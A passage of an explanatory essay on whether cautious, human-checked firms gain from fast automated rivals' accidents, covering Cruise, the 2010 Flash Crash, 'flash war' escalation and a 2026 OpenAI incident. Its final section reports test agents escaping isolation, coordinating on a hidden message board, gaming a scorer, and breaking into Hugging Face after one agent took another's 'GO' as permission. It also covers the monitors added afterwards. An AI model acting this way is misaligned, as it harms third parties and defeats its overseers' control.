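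The same inequality shows how switching and fear arise. If passengers come to believe after a crash that the other airline's risk is higher by ten in a million, the threshold falls from $5 million to $500,000 and many more of them will pay the extra $5. If they decide instead that flying in general is more dangerous, the risk difference between the two airlines and the threshold stay the same, so the careful airline gains no passengers from its rival and loses those who stop flying. The slower actor therefore gains to the extent that customers blame the company rather than the product.

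### Reading the signs in one's own market

Fear of flying hurts all airlines, but fear of driverless cars should help human drivers, who sell the same trip without the feared machine. A human check can give a slower actor the same advantage, depending on what customers come to fear. If the automatic shop's software pays out money wrongly, its customers may become wary of automatic refunds, and the shop with clerks can advertise them. If the software leaks card numbers, customers may become wary of buying online at all, and having clerks won't help.

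Officials can spread the fear caused by an accident to a whole technology or limit it to one company. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), issued by San Francisco on the day of the suspension, repeated the city's call for the state to reverse the unlimited expansion of all driverless cars. Had the state agreed, Waymo would have suffered for Cruise's accident and human drivers would have gained. But the DMV acted only against Cruise, and Waymo benefited. Suspending a single firm helps whichever competitor is ready to serve its customers, whether or not that competitor has a human check. A rule for the whole technology helps the slower actor only if the rule does not also cover that actor's product.

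Spare capacity is easier to check in advance. If Cruise's passengers had found no Waymo, they would have called a human driver, and the slower side would have needed enough drivers on the road that evening. If a slower actor has no room for new customers, they will go to the next fast firm, which can usually add capacity by running more copies of its software, although a taxi company also has to buy the cars.

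The slower actor can also apply the method of Bosch and colleagues to its own sales, without waiting for a disaster. For example, the clerks' shop might sell in some towns where the automatic shop is popular and in others where hardly anyone uses it. If the clerks' sales rise by 3% in the first group of towns and fall by 1% in the second after a minor fault at the automatic shop, then fear has reduced their sales by about 1% everywhere, and customers switching from the automatic shop have added about 4% where the two compete. If sales instead fall by 1% in both groups, the automatic shop's customers are not switching to the clerks, and a larger accident is more likely to frighten the clerks' own customers than to bring them new ones.

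## Finding out who else pays: the 2010 Flash Crash and military escalation

Some accidents harm a competitor directly, beyond frightening a few customers, because the competitor trades in the same market, or patrols the same sea, as the machine that goes wrong. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. Those who lost money included small investors who had nothing to do with the fast trading that made the fall so steep.

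### A large order on a nervous afternoon

The fullest official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and for shares. The crash began in the market for the *E-mini*, a futures contract. Its price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so traders use it to bet on the whole stock market or to insure themselves against a fall. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day.

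Investors were already worried about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index had fallen about 2.5%, and the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion. Traders call these waiting orders the market's *depth*. When depth is low, a large seller soon uses up the orders at the best prices and has to accept worse ones.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against further losses. The regulators did not name it, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial. The company left the sale to an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

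The same company had sold at least as many contracts in a single day once in the previous twelve months. That time, its staff entered some of the orders by hand and used algorithms that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. No crash followed. On 6 May the whole sale took 20 minutes. The market may well have been calmer during the slower sale, but it is rare to find one firm doing the same job with and without a person's judgement along the way.

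### How the selling fed on itself

The algorithm's weakness was that it sold in proportion to trading volume, which is a poor guide to how many buyers are left. If 40,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 3,600 in the next. If traders then began passing the same contracts back and forth, volume could double to 80,000 without any new buyers who meant to keep them. The algorithm would then try to sell 7,200, giving the traders still more contracts to pass around.

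The regulators' timeline shows something close to this:

- From 2:32, high-frequency traders were among the first to buy, and they built up about 3,300 contracts. *Arbitrageurs*, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling into the stock market.
- Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their risk. In doing so they traded nearly 140,000, a third of all volume, and the algorithm sped up. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.
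- Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. Depth was down to about $58 million, less than 1% of its morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.
- At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.
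- The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, by then into a rising market.

Duffy (2010), who chaired the exchange's parent company, told the US Senate that the pause came after the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of 1,100 contracts. Those sales, about one seventieth the size of the fund's order, caused a fall of more than 1%.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out why the market was falling. It helped because traders could still send in orders while the exchange held back all trades, which gave buyers time to arrive. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does every morning. The check that ended the fall was therefore automatic, and like Virtu's freeze on its own trading, it barely affects fast firms on an ordinary day.

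### Human checks that made the fall worse

CME Group, the exchange's parent company, pointed out that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause while shares kept falling steeply. The company was praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also say that a second crisis, in individual stocks, began at about that moment.

No market-wide pause stopped share trading that afternoon, but many firms had set their own software to stop when prices moved too far, so that a person could assess the situation before trading resumed. A careful firm ought to have a human check like this. Those people had minutes to judge whether the prices were data errors, how much their firm could afford to lose, and whether the exchanges would cancel trades afterwards. Some feared a catastrophe that they had not heard about yet. Many firms then offered to buy less, and a significant number left the market completely.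 Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their usual stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

In *Remarks Before the Investment Company Institute's General Membership Meeting* (2011), Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, called these decisions rational for each firm but "extremely disruptive" taken together. Each firm that paused for human review removed a buyer while others kept selling, so the human check protected the firms that had it but left anyone who still had to sell with worse prices. The pause in Chicago had the opposite effect because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same time.

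Many of the remaining sellers were small investors. On a normal day, the firms that handle their orders buy many of the shares themselves. That afternoon, these firms sent most of the orders on to the public exchanges, where buyers were disappearing. Some orders were filled at *stub quotes*, prices such as one cent that market makers had posted only to satisfy a rule requiring them to always quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors traded about 2 billion shares, more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 prices. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 stocks and funds, were at least 60% away from those prices, including some at a penny and others at $100,000.

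### Disputes over the cause

The regulators treated the fund's sale as the trigger, but it was only about 1.5% of the 5 million E-minis traded that day. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, write that economists have had no compelling explanation for why such seemingly small sales move a busy market so far.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. They had the exchange's records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, including which accounts were on each side. They classified 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts active on the day of the crash as high-frequency traders. Together these 16 rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order of 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues remarked that, from a chart of these traders'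 holdings with the dates removed, nobody could tell which of the four days was the crash.

In the final version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues confirmed that the fast traders' buying and selling followed prices in much the same way during the fall as on the days before. This shows only that they did not panic. Software that always sells its contracts within minutes does little harm when there are plenty of buyers, but it pushes the price down when there are hardly any.

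The earlier version also describes how fast traders cost slower ones money on ordinary days. Suppose buying orders for only 100 contracts remain at 1,000.00. A fast trader sees that the price is about to drop, sells 100 contracts to those last buyers, and immediately offers to buy 100 at the next price down, 999.75. If the selling continues, he makes $12.50 on each contract, or $1,250. If it stops, he can usually buy back at about the price he sold at and lose nothing. In the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders did 34% of the buying that accepted other traders' offers, but 58% of it just before the price rose. Slower traders get slightly worse prices, and slower market makers respond by holding fewer contracts, which leaves the market less able to absorb a sale of 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure this cost, because the futures regulator shut off academics'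 access to the data after their first results came out.

Menkveld and Yueshen, whose 2019 paper is also called *The Flash Crash*, put more weight on the arbitrageurs. When arbitrage works, arbitrageurs pass the pressure from E-mini sales in Chicago on to buyers in every connected market. Menkveld and Yueshen found suggestive evidence that this link broke, which left the fund with only the buyers in Chicago. According to INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the research, the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

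Menkveld and Yueshen also contradicted Nanex, a market-data company that had defended the fund. They found that about half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which take whatever price is available. Nanex had argued that the fund never sent orders that would execute at once against a waiting buyer. If it had only posted offers and waited for buyers, it could hardly have driven the price down.

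In 2015 US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May. He had for years practised *spoofing*, placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel so that other traders would expect the price to fall. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. But by the authorities' own account he switched off his spoofing program at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and economists who examined the whole order book at millisecond resolution thought it highly unlikely that he was to blame. His guilty plea established that he had deceived the market, not that he had caused the crash. If his orders did matter much, the Flash Crash was partly an attack, and a slower actor could learn less from it about accidents.

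Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit" for the Flash Crash. The fund's algorithm had done what the fund asked, the fast traders had traded as usual, and the market makers had followed their own safety procedures. This is bad for a slower competitor, because customers had no particular firm to leave. After the Cruise crash, by contrast, one company lost its licence and its passengers needed another taxi.

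### What each group lost or gained

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted the remaining accounts by their trading over the whole day. *Fundamental* buyers bought much more than they sold, and fundamental sellers did the reverse. Both groups were probably mostly institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds. *Opportunistic* traders, who include arbitrageurs, moved in and out of positions. The table gives each group's purchases minus its sales, in E-mini contracts. The figures for opportunistic traders are calculated from their total purchases and total sales.

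| Group | While the price fell (2:32 to 2:45) | While it recovered (2:45 to 3:08) |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental sellers, including the fund | −83,599 | −110,177 |
| Fundamental buyers | +49,665 | +110,369 |
| Opportunistic traders | +31,446 | +3,909 |

By 3:08 the price was back near its level before the fall, so traders who had bought at the low prices in between had made money and those who had sold had lost it. If the fundamental buyers paid on average 2% less during the recovery than the price the market returned to, they gained about $120 million on 110,369 contracts. Some patient investors therefore profited from the accident, but mainly at the expense of other investors like themselves. Fundamental investors as a whole could come out ahead only if the fast and opportunistic traders lost money, and the fast traders did not.

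Schapiro said in 2011 that high-frequency traders had turned "a very down day for many investors" into a very profitable one for themselves, but she gave no amount. She compared them with the *specialists* of 1962, who worked on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange to keep trading going, and who faced a similar sudden fall without obvious news that year. The specialists did about 17% of the trading and on balance bought as prices dropped, while the high-frequency traders of 2010 did well over half and on balance sold. The Dow was down 6.3% at its worst in 1962 and 9.9% in 2010.

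This is not clear evidence for people over machines, because the specialists also worked under different rules. Schapiro (2010) explains in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* that the exchange obliged them to support the market and forbade them to push prices down in a decline. Most of the firms that replaced them had few such duties or none. The specialists may therefore have bought because of their rules rather than because they were human.

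A fast actor that earns more in a crash has little reason to prevent the next one. In a 2025 report on AI in the financial system, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely, without being told to. The Committee did not claim to have seen a model do this, but if one did, its owner would profit from the accident at everyone else's expense. The Committee also worried that firms relying on similar models would all sell at the same time.

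The selling fund lost at most about $210 million compared with selling everything at the 2:32 price, because the E-mini fell 5.1% between then and its lowest point. It sold about 35,000 contracts on the way down and the rest as the price recovered, so its loss was probably well below that. A mutual fund manages other people's savings, so its customers bore the loss. The fund would normally count as a slower actor, but it had an accident because it used a fast actor's tool for 20 minutes.

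Small investors lost money mainly through *stop-loss orders*, standing instructions to sell a share if its price falls to a certain level. Financial Advisor gives the example of somebody who owns a $40 share and sets the order at $30, expecting to lose no more than $10. If the price goes straight from $40 to $20, the broker sells at $20. Schapiro estimated in 2010 that the crash had triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders between 2:30 and 3:00. As a "hypothetical illustration", she said these investors would have lost more than $200 million if each had sold at 10% below the day's closing price. Writers sometimes mistakenly repeat the $200 million as a measured loss.

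Some of these sellers got their shares back. According to the SEC, as the markets closed that day, exchange officials agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many more trades at badly depressed prices stood. An investor whose $40 share sold for $15 would have got it back, while one whose $40 share sold for $17 would have lost $23.

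The cancellations also hurt traders who had bought during the panic, as a patient competitor is supposed to do. Rescuing the victims of an accident can thus take away the reward for having been ready for it. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $15 during the panic and sells them ten minutes later at $38, for a profit of $23,000. That evening the exchange cancels his purchase but not his sale, which was close to the normal price. He gets his $15,000 back but has sold 1,000 shares he no longer owns. If he has to buy them at $40, he loses $2,000. Traders knew something like this could happen, and the regulators found that it was one of the worries that kept firms out of the market.

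### Why patient investors mostly stayed out

Schapiro had heard "over and over again" from long-term investors that they would have been strong buyers during the fall if they had had the chance. A fast rival's mistake had put shares on sale at a large discount, which is what a slower actor hopes for. But the discount lasted only minutes, and the fall was so quick that many of these investors suspected a disaster they hadn't heard about. They sensibly waited to find out, and by the time they knew, prices had recovered. A human check is meant to give people time to notice that a price is absurd, but here the check took longer than the absurd price lasted.

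An investor could have avoided this by placing a standing order beforehand. An order to buy a $40 share at $30 would have gone through with nobody at the screen, though with the risk that the price had fallen for a good reason. A slower actor that wants to profit from accidents lasting minutes has to decide in advance, so during the accident it will be acting as automatically as its rival.

The accident also frightened people away from the stock market. Brokers told the SEC that individual investors had pulled back, and money left US stock mutual funds every week from the crash until Schapiro's speech in September, though she granted that there could be a variety of reasons. In a survey that June, more than 80% of US financial advisers said that too much reliance on computers and high-frequency trading had been a main cause of the day's swings. Passengers frightened by a driverless taxi accident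 might call a human driver instead, but by then automated systems carried out nearly all orders for shares, so nervous investors could leave the stock market but could not easily switch to a slower one. The funds that investors withdrew from were themselves mostly slower actors.

Within weeks of the crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced a trial that would pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% in five minutes. This would have done little on the day, since Schapiro said in 2011 that at least 98% of the trades and 84% of the securities caught up in the disruption would have been unaffected. The exchanges then proposed a 5% limit, with 15 seconds for buyers to appear before a full pause. The SEC also banned stub quotes and required brokers to run risk checks on orders before they reach the market, a rule it later used against Knight. Neither these measures nor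 the later order against Knight required a person to approve trades, so firms that already relied on human approval gained no advantage.

### When the machines belong to two armies

Scharre's warning of a "flash war" draws on the events of May 2010. Suppose two navies fly armed drones over a disputed strait, and each has set its software to keep 10% more in the air than the other. One side starts with 10. After 20 responses, one of the navies has about 67. If each response takes a second, this happens in 20 seconds, and no officer has decided to send 67 drones. Each navy's rule is about as reasonable as selling 9% of the previous minute's volume, and testing either system alone would reveal no fault. With that many armed drones close together, one that misclassifies a turn as an attack may be enough to start the shooting.

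A human check on one side alone does more good in a military escalation than it did in the stock market. A trading firm that pauses takes a buyer out of a falling market, but a navy that pauses removes one of the two sides driving the escalation. If one navy needs an hour for an officer to approve each response, the other navy's software has nothing new to respond to during that hour. The same 20 steps then take about ten hours, which is long enough for somebody to telephone. The slower navy is slightly outnumbered while the officer decides. If the other side is already firing, though, an hour's delay is useless, as it would be against a salvo of rockets.

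RAND, a US research institute that does much of its work for the armed forces, explored such a conflict in a wargame published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players commanded the forces of several countries in an imagined future crisis in East Asia, with autonomous weapons in wide use. RAND's researchers reported that the speed of these weapons led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed their weapons' level of autonomy to show resolve. This is worrying for anyone who relies on the human check, since a government may remove it during a crisis, when it is needed most. One game with a small group of players can show how escalation might happen, but not how often.

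If a rival's weapon can hit you by mistake, its accidents are worth much less than they would be in business. Suppose that each mistake by the rival's drones destroys one ship. If the ship is the rival's own, the slower navy gains the equivalent of one ship. If the ship belongs to the slower navy, it loses one, and there is a 2% chance that the incident starts a war that costs it the equivalent of 1,000 ships. That adds an expected loss of 20:

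*value of a mistake = (share that hit the rival × 1) − (share that hit you × 21)*

If about one in 22 of the rival's mistakes hits the slower navy's ships, the mistakes neither help nor hurt the slower navy overall. If the share is higher, the slower navy would be better off if the rival made no mistakes. The numbers are invented, but with any realistic estimate of the harm from a war, the acceptable share is small, and with nuclear weapons it is practically zero.

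This is why the best-known example used to argue for a human check is one in which the other side had the check. On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors what the system had detected, and they would have had only minutes to decide how to respond. He reported the warning as a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches.

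Petrov later explained that a real American attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the alarm. He had most of what the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked: a few minutes, a second source of information, and enough technical training to know how the computer might be wrong. Even so, he was not certain, and he doubted that his colleagues on other shifts would have done the same. Passing on the alarm might not have led to a launch, because other people would still have had to decide. The case shows that a person can catch an error that a machine reports with high confidence, but it is a single success that depended on who happened to be on duty.

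The United States would have gained nothing from a Soviet computer error that ended in a nuclear attack on American cities. It was better off because a careful man was on duty on the Soviet side. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made the general case in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the think tank that published Scharre's study. He argued that military superiority is not the same as security, because a pathogen, computer virus or AI system that a rival releases by accident can do as much damage abroad as at home. He found little reassurance in keeping humans in the decision, since they depend on information from the machines. He wanted the United States and its rivals to agree on how to report accidents and to plan jointly for dealing with them, which would mean helping a competitor recover from its mistakes.

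## Testing the claim on the AI laboratories of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, a modest example of Danzig's fear that a rival's AI system might do damage outside its owner's walls. OpenAI then stopped part of its training twice in three months, while its competitors were free to carry on. All four questions therefore apply to a single industry in a single year. However, these events can show only whether an accident helps a rival, not whether it helps a human-checked one, because none of the large laboratories has a person approve each thing its agents do.

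### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, partly to decide what safeguards the models would need. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task, in a test environment without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents got round both restrictions. They left each other messages on a shared internal system, reached the internet and searched it for answers to their tasks. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, where AI developers share models and data. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

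OpenAI let outsiders check its account. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of only six days. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they point out. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

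The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to a passage Willison quotes from the report. Reading them at a minute each would have taken almost 1,200 hours, so keeping up during that week would have required about 21 people reading eight hours a day. Those readers would have seen only what the agents told each other, not what they did.

The attack grew out of the agents' cheating. Within four hours, they had found a trick that produced an answer to every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept these answers, because they had read that the program also checked how an agent had reached its answer. OpenAI says its version of the scorer made no such check. Breaking into another company did not improve the agents' scores.

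Some of them had written in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, so it would not count as an accident under the narrower definition in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. One agent stopped for that reason. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and carried on. In effect, the agents had created an approval step that involved no human. Other agents refused to take part, which slightly qualifies Scharre's picture of a fleet in which every copy makes the same mistake, but their refusals did not stop the rest.

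### Two months of warnings

The first message appeared on 12 May, 68 days before the security alert that led OpenAI to the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the shared system. The security team closed one hole and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages. The leaders of that response did not know what the messages meant. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

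Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents the next day. As at Knight, where 97 emails went unread, people inside the company had the information weeks or hours before the damage, but it did not reach anyone who understood it and could act.

Perrow would hardly have called this a normal accident. The agents did combine several flaws that nobody had known about, but OpenAI had also left the tests without safeguards it already used elsewhere, including software that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble. When OpenAI later ran the current version of that software on the records, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This makes the software look better than it was at the time, because OpenAI had since improved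 it using what the investigation uncovered. A separate test found that a model can be more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when it runs with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT.

OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting something. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, or they are expected to stop the activity. If that works, a serious error would run for about an hour instead of eight days. By the multiplication used for the two shops, the loss would be nearly 200 times smaller, and nobody would have to approve an agent's actions beforehand. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases by itself, which moves its remedy further from the human check.

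Whether it works is less certain. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, two months after OpenAI started closing such routes. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company admitting that the agents it then set to attack its repaired defences again escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI found and fixed those flaws itself, which is the purpose of such a test. Still, a competitor might reasonably conclude that the accidents will go on for a while, as the Patriot's did.

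### Which laboratory errs most

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed hacks that their models had also carried out without instructions, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI's was the only case in which a model had escaped from a closed test. In the others, somebody had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake. Meta's case, described in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), began with a mistake by an independent testing company. OpenAI reported a similar mistake at Irregular, a firm that tests its models. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

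These reports are a poor basis for ranking the laboratories, because they depend partly on how hard each one looked. OpenAI would rank worst, having informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But it found these cases by reviewing its models' activity after the July attack, and a laboratory that had not looked would have had nobody to inform. The UK exercise described earlier would instead rank Anthropic worst, since its model took nearly all of the unauthorised actions there.

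Nobody appears to have published how many hours agents ran at each laboratory, so accident rates again cannot be calculated. Many of the incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, for which the laboratories deliberately lower their safeguards. A high accident rate in such tests may be a poor guide to the accident rate of the agents that customers use.

The comparison includes no human-checked laboratory, and we can't assume that one would have had a clean record. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and OpenAI's agents were producing thousands of messages a day. A laboratory that made its staff approve every action would run far fewer agents, and that alone might prevent most of the harm, while the staff's judgement might add little.

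### Twenty-five days, or somewhat more

The accidents harmed OpenAI mainly by delaying its work. The largest interruptions affected *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After 20 July | Halted research work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that reach the internet, then restored it piece by piece |
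| By 30 July | Altman, its chief executive, said the break-in had forced it to pause training |
| 7 August | Found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking ability, and restricted work on it |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 26 August | Reported that the largest run was still on hold |
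| Early September | Began releasing Astra |
| 20 September | Began a second pause, covering training and internal use of its most advanced models |
| 1 October | Resumed training with internet access barred |

Reports differ on when the first pause happened. ABC News presented the 18 August announcement as a pause to come, but OpenAI describes it in the past tense in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's remark about a pause on 30 July. The date matters because TechSpot, in *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026), wondered how far Bernie Sanders' threat of Senate action had influenced the decision. Sanders made the threat about ten days after Altman's remark, so it cannot have caused the pause Altman described, though it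 may have affected what OpenAI did next.

The second pause also has two explanations. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed odd behaviour by its agents on federal websites. Later accounts attribute it to the research model's escape. The escape fits the dates better, because OpenAI counts 11 days from the start of the pause to 1 October, which means the pause began five days before the disclosure about the websites.

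The pauses of two weeks and 11 days total 25 days, a little under 7% of a year. A careful laboratory that required a person's approval for everything its agents did would still have lost ground to OpenAI over 2026 if the approvals slowed its work by more than 7%. Anthropic's 25% figure for auto mode implies that developers who approve commands by hand work about 20% slower. That figure is for ordinary coding, so it is only a rough guide to a laboratory's research, but it is nearly three times the share of the year lost to the pauses.

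The 25-day figure may be too low. If OpenAI would otherwise have started its largest run just after 20 July, that run was 37 days late by 26 August and still had not begun. Adding the 11 days of September gives 48 days, or 13% of a year. But OpenAI's other research and products continued during the August pause, so counting every day as fully lost overstates the damage. Some of the delay also had little to do with the accident. OpenAI slowed Astra because of its capabilities, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports the company's statement that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

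Monitoring is a less visible cost than a pause, but it recurs every year. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. It does not say what share of its computing goes on monitored work, but if, as a guess, the share were half, monitoring would add 10% to the bill, and the same budget would buy about 9% less. A human-checked laboratory might therefore have nearly kept level with OpenAI in OpenAI's worst year. In a year without pauses it would fall behind again, though by less than before.

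The investigation was cheap relative to OpenAI's revenue. Experts told Fortune (2026) that its computing had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI was reportedly earning about $5.7 million an hour by the end of November, so the computing cost between 42 minutes and two and a half hours of sales. This leaves out staff time, lost research and the new defences, for which OpenAI has published no figure. OpenAI (2026) says that the unreleased model involved, which it has since deactivated, was a research prototype never meant for the public, so it did not lose a product either.

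### Customers spent more with OpenAI

OpenAI caught up with Anthropic in the months after July. If the accidents had driven customers away, OpenAI's sales should have suffered in that period. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* cites an analysis of about 120,000 companies that use the two developers' tools. Anthropic had three-quarters of their spending at the beginning of 2026, and by September the two were roughly even.

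Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the first two quarters "pretty rough" and said that sales took off in the third, thanks to a new model and better coding tools. He was speaking for a company that hoped to sell shares to the public, but the spending analysis came from an outside firm, OpenRouter. The new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models in the July attack.

The customers' behaviour makes sense because the harm fell elsewhere. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked. A company that used OpenAI's models to write code could read about Hugging Face and see no change in its own work. The pedestrian in San Francisco was not Cruise's customer either, but a regulator could take away Cruise's licence. OpenAI itself decided to pause, and it resumed when it judged its defences good enough.

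OpenAI's releases hardly slowed. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra began reaching customers in early September, about four weeks after the company restricted work on it. By the end of November, OpenAI had launched another model, GPT-6.2.

The best evidence for the hopeful view comes from the autumn. Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's growth had stalled since the end of September. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below its target for the quarter. That implies a target of roughly $62 billion and a gap of $12 billion a year. If the pauses had caused the entire gap, they would have cost OpenAI about $1 billion a month in sales, far more than the investigation did.

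The timing fits, since training OpenAI lost in the summer could plausibly have weakened its autumn models. The Journal's sources blamed much of the shortfall on a sluggish debut for GPT-6.2, but they did not attribute the slow debut to the pauses, and a model can disappoint for many other reasons. In late November NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", but OpenAI gave no amount. OpenAI was then arguing for common safety standards that would bind its competitors, so it had a reason to emphasise what it had lost by acting alone.

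### No clear winner among the rivals

Anthropic had the most to gain from a setback at OpenAI. In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest public share offering in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), while OpenAI put off its own offering until 2027. Mint reports that by early November OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion it first sought from private investors, at a lower valuation than it had hoped for, and attributes this to general nervousness about AI. Anthropic's offering came during the same nervous months, which suggests that investors saw some difference between the two companies, but several things besides the accidents could explain it, including Anthropic's revenue.

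Anthropic also delayed some of its own work, which a competitor bent on profiting from OpenAI's troubles would not have done. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. That is 42 days, against OpenAI's 25, though the two companies stopped different kinds of work and Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first. Dozens of its engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees are following.

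This is surprising, because slowing down alone looks like a losing move. Axios called the laboratories' position a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two equal laboratories can each pause for six weeks or carry on. If both pause, both are safer and neither gains on the other. If only one pauses, the other gains a six-week lead. So each is better off carrying on, whatever the other does, unless it values safety more than six weeks of lead. Anthropic seemed to reason this way in February 2026, when it dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if its models outran its ability to control them.

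OpenAI and Anthropic have since both slowed down without a binding agreement. An accident may have contributed, because a laboratory that has just watched its agents attack a third party has reason to see continuing as riskier. This explains OpenAI's pauses well, but for Anthropic it is only a guess, and Amodei's own explanation counts against it.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry in August to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when the cars line up behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. He admitted that the analogy was imperfect because the laboratories had no formal agreement. Slower actors do better under this analogy than he suggests, because a safety car also lets the cars at the back close up on the leader. A human-checked laboratory could have caught up a little during the pauses, provided they did not apply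 to it too and it kept working.

The competitors that might have narrowed the gap were fast ones. Bloomberg reports growing competition from Chinese developers, including Minimax, whose shares rose almost 50% after it released a well-reviewed model, then lost part of the gain. Investors were evidently responding to the model, not to the events at Hugging Face. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones that anyone can download, to soon be as capable as those in the July attack. If so, one of the companies that were catching up may have the next accident of this kind.

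The spending figures cover only the split between two makers of AI agents, so they would not include a company that gave up on agents and hired programmers. There is little sign that many did. OpenAI said its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, which included the attack and both pauses.

### The bill for everyone else

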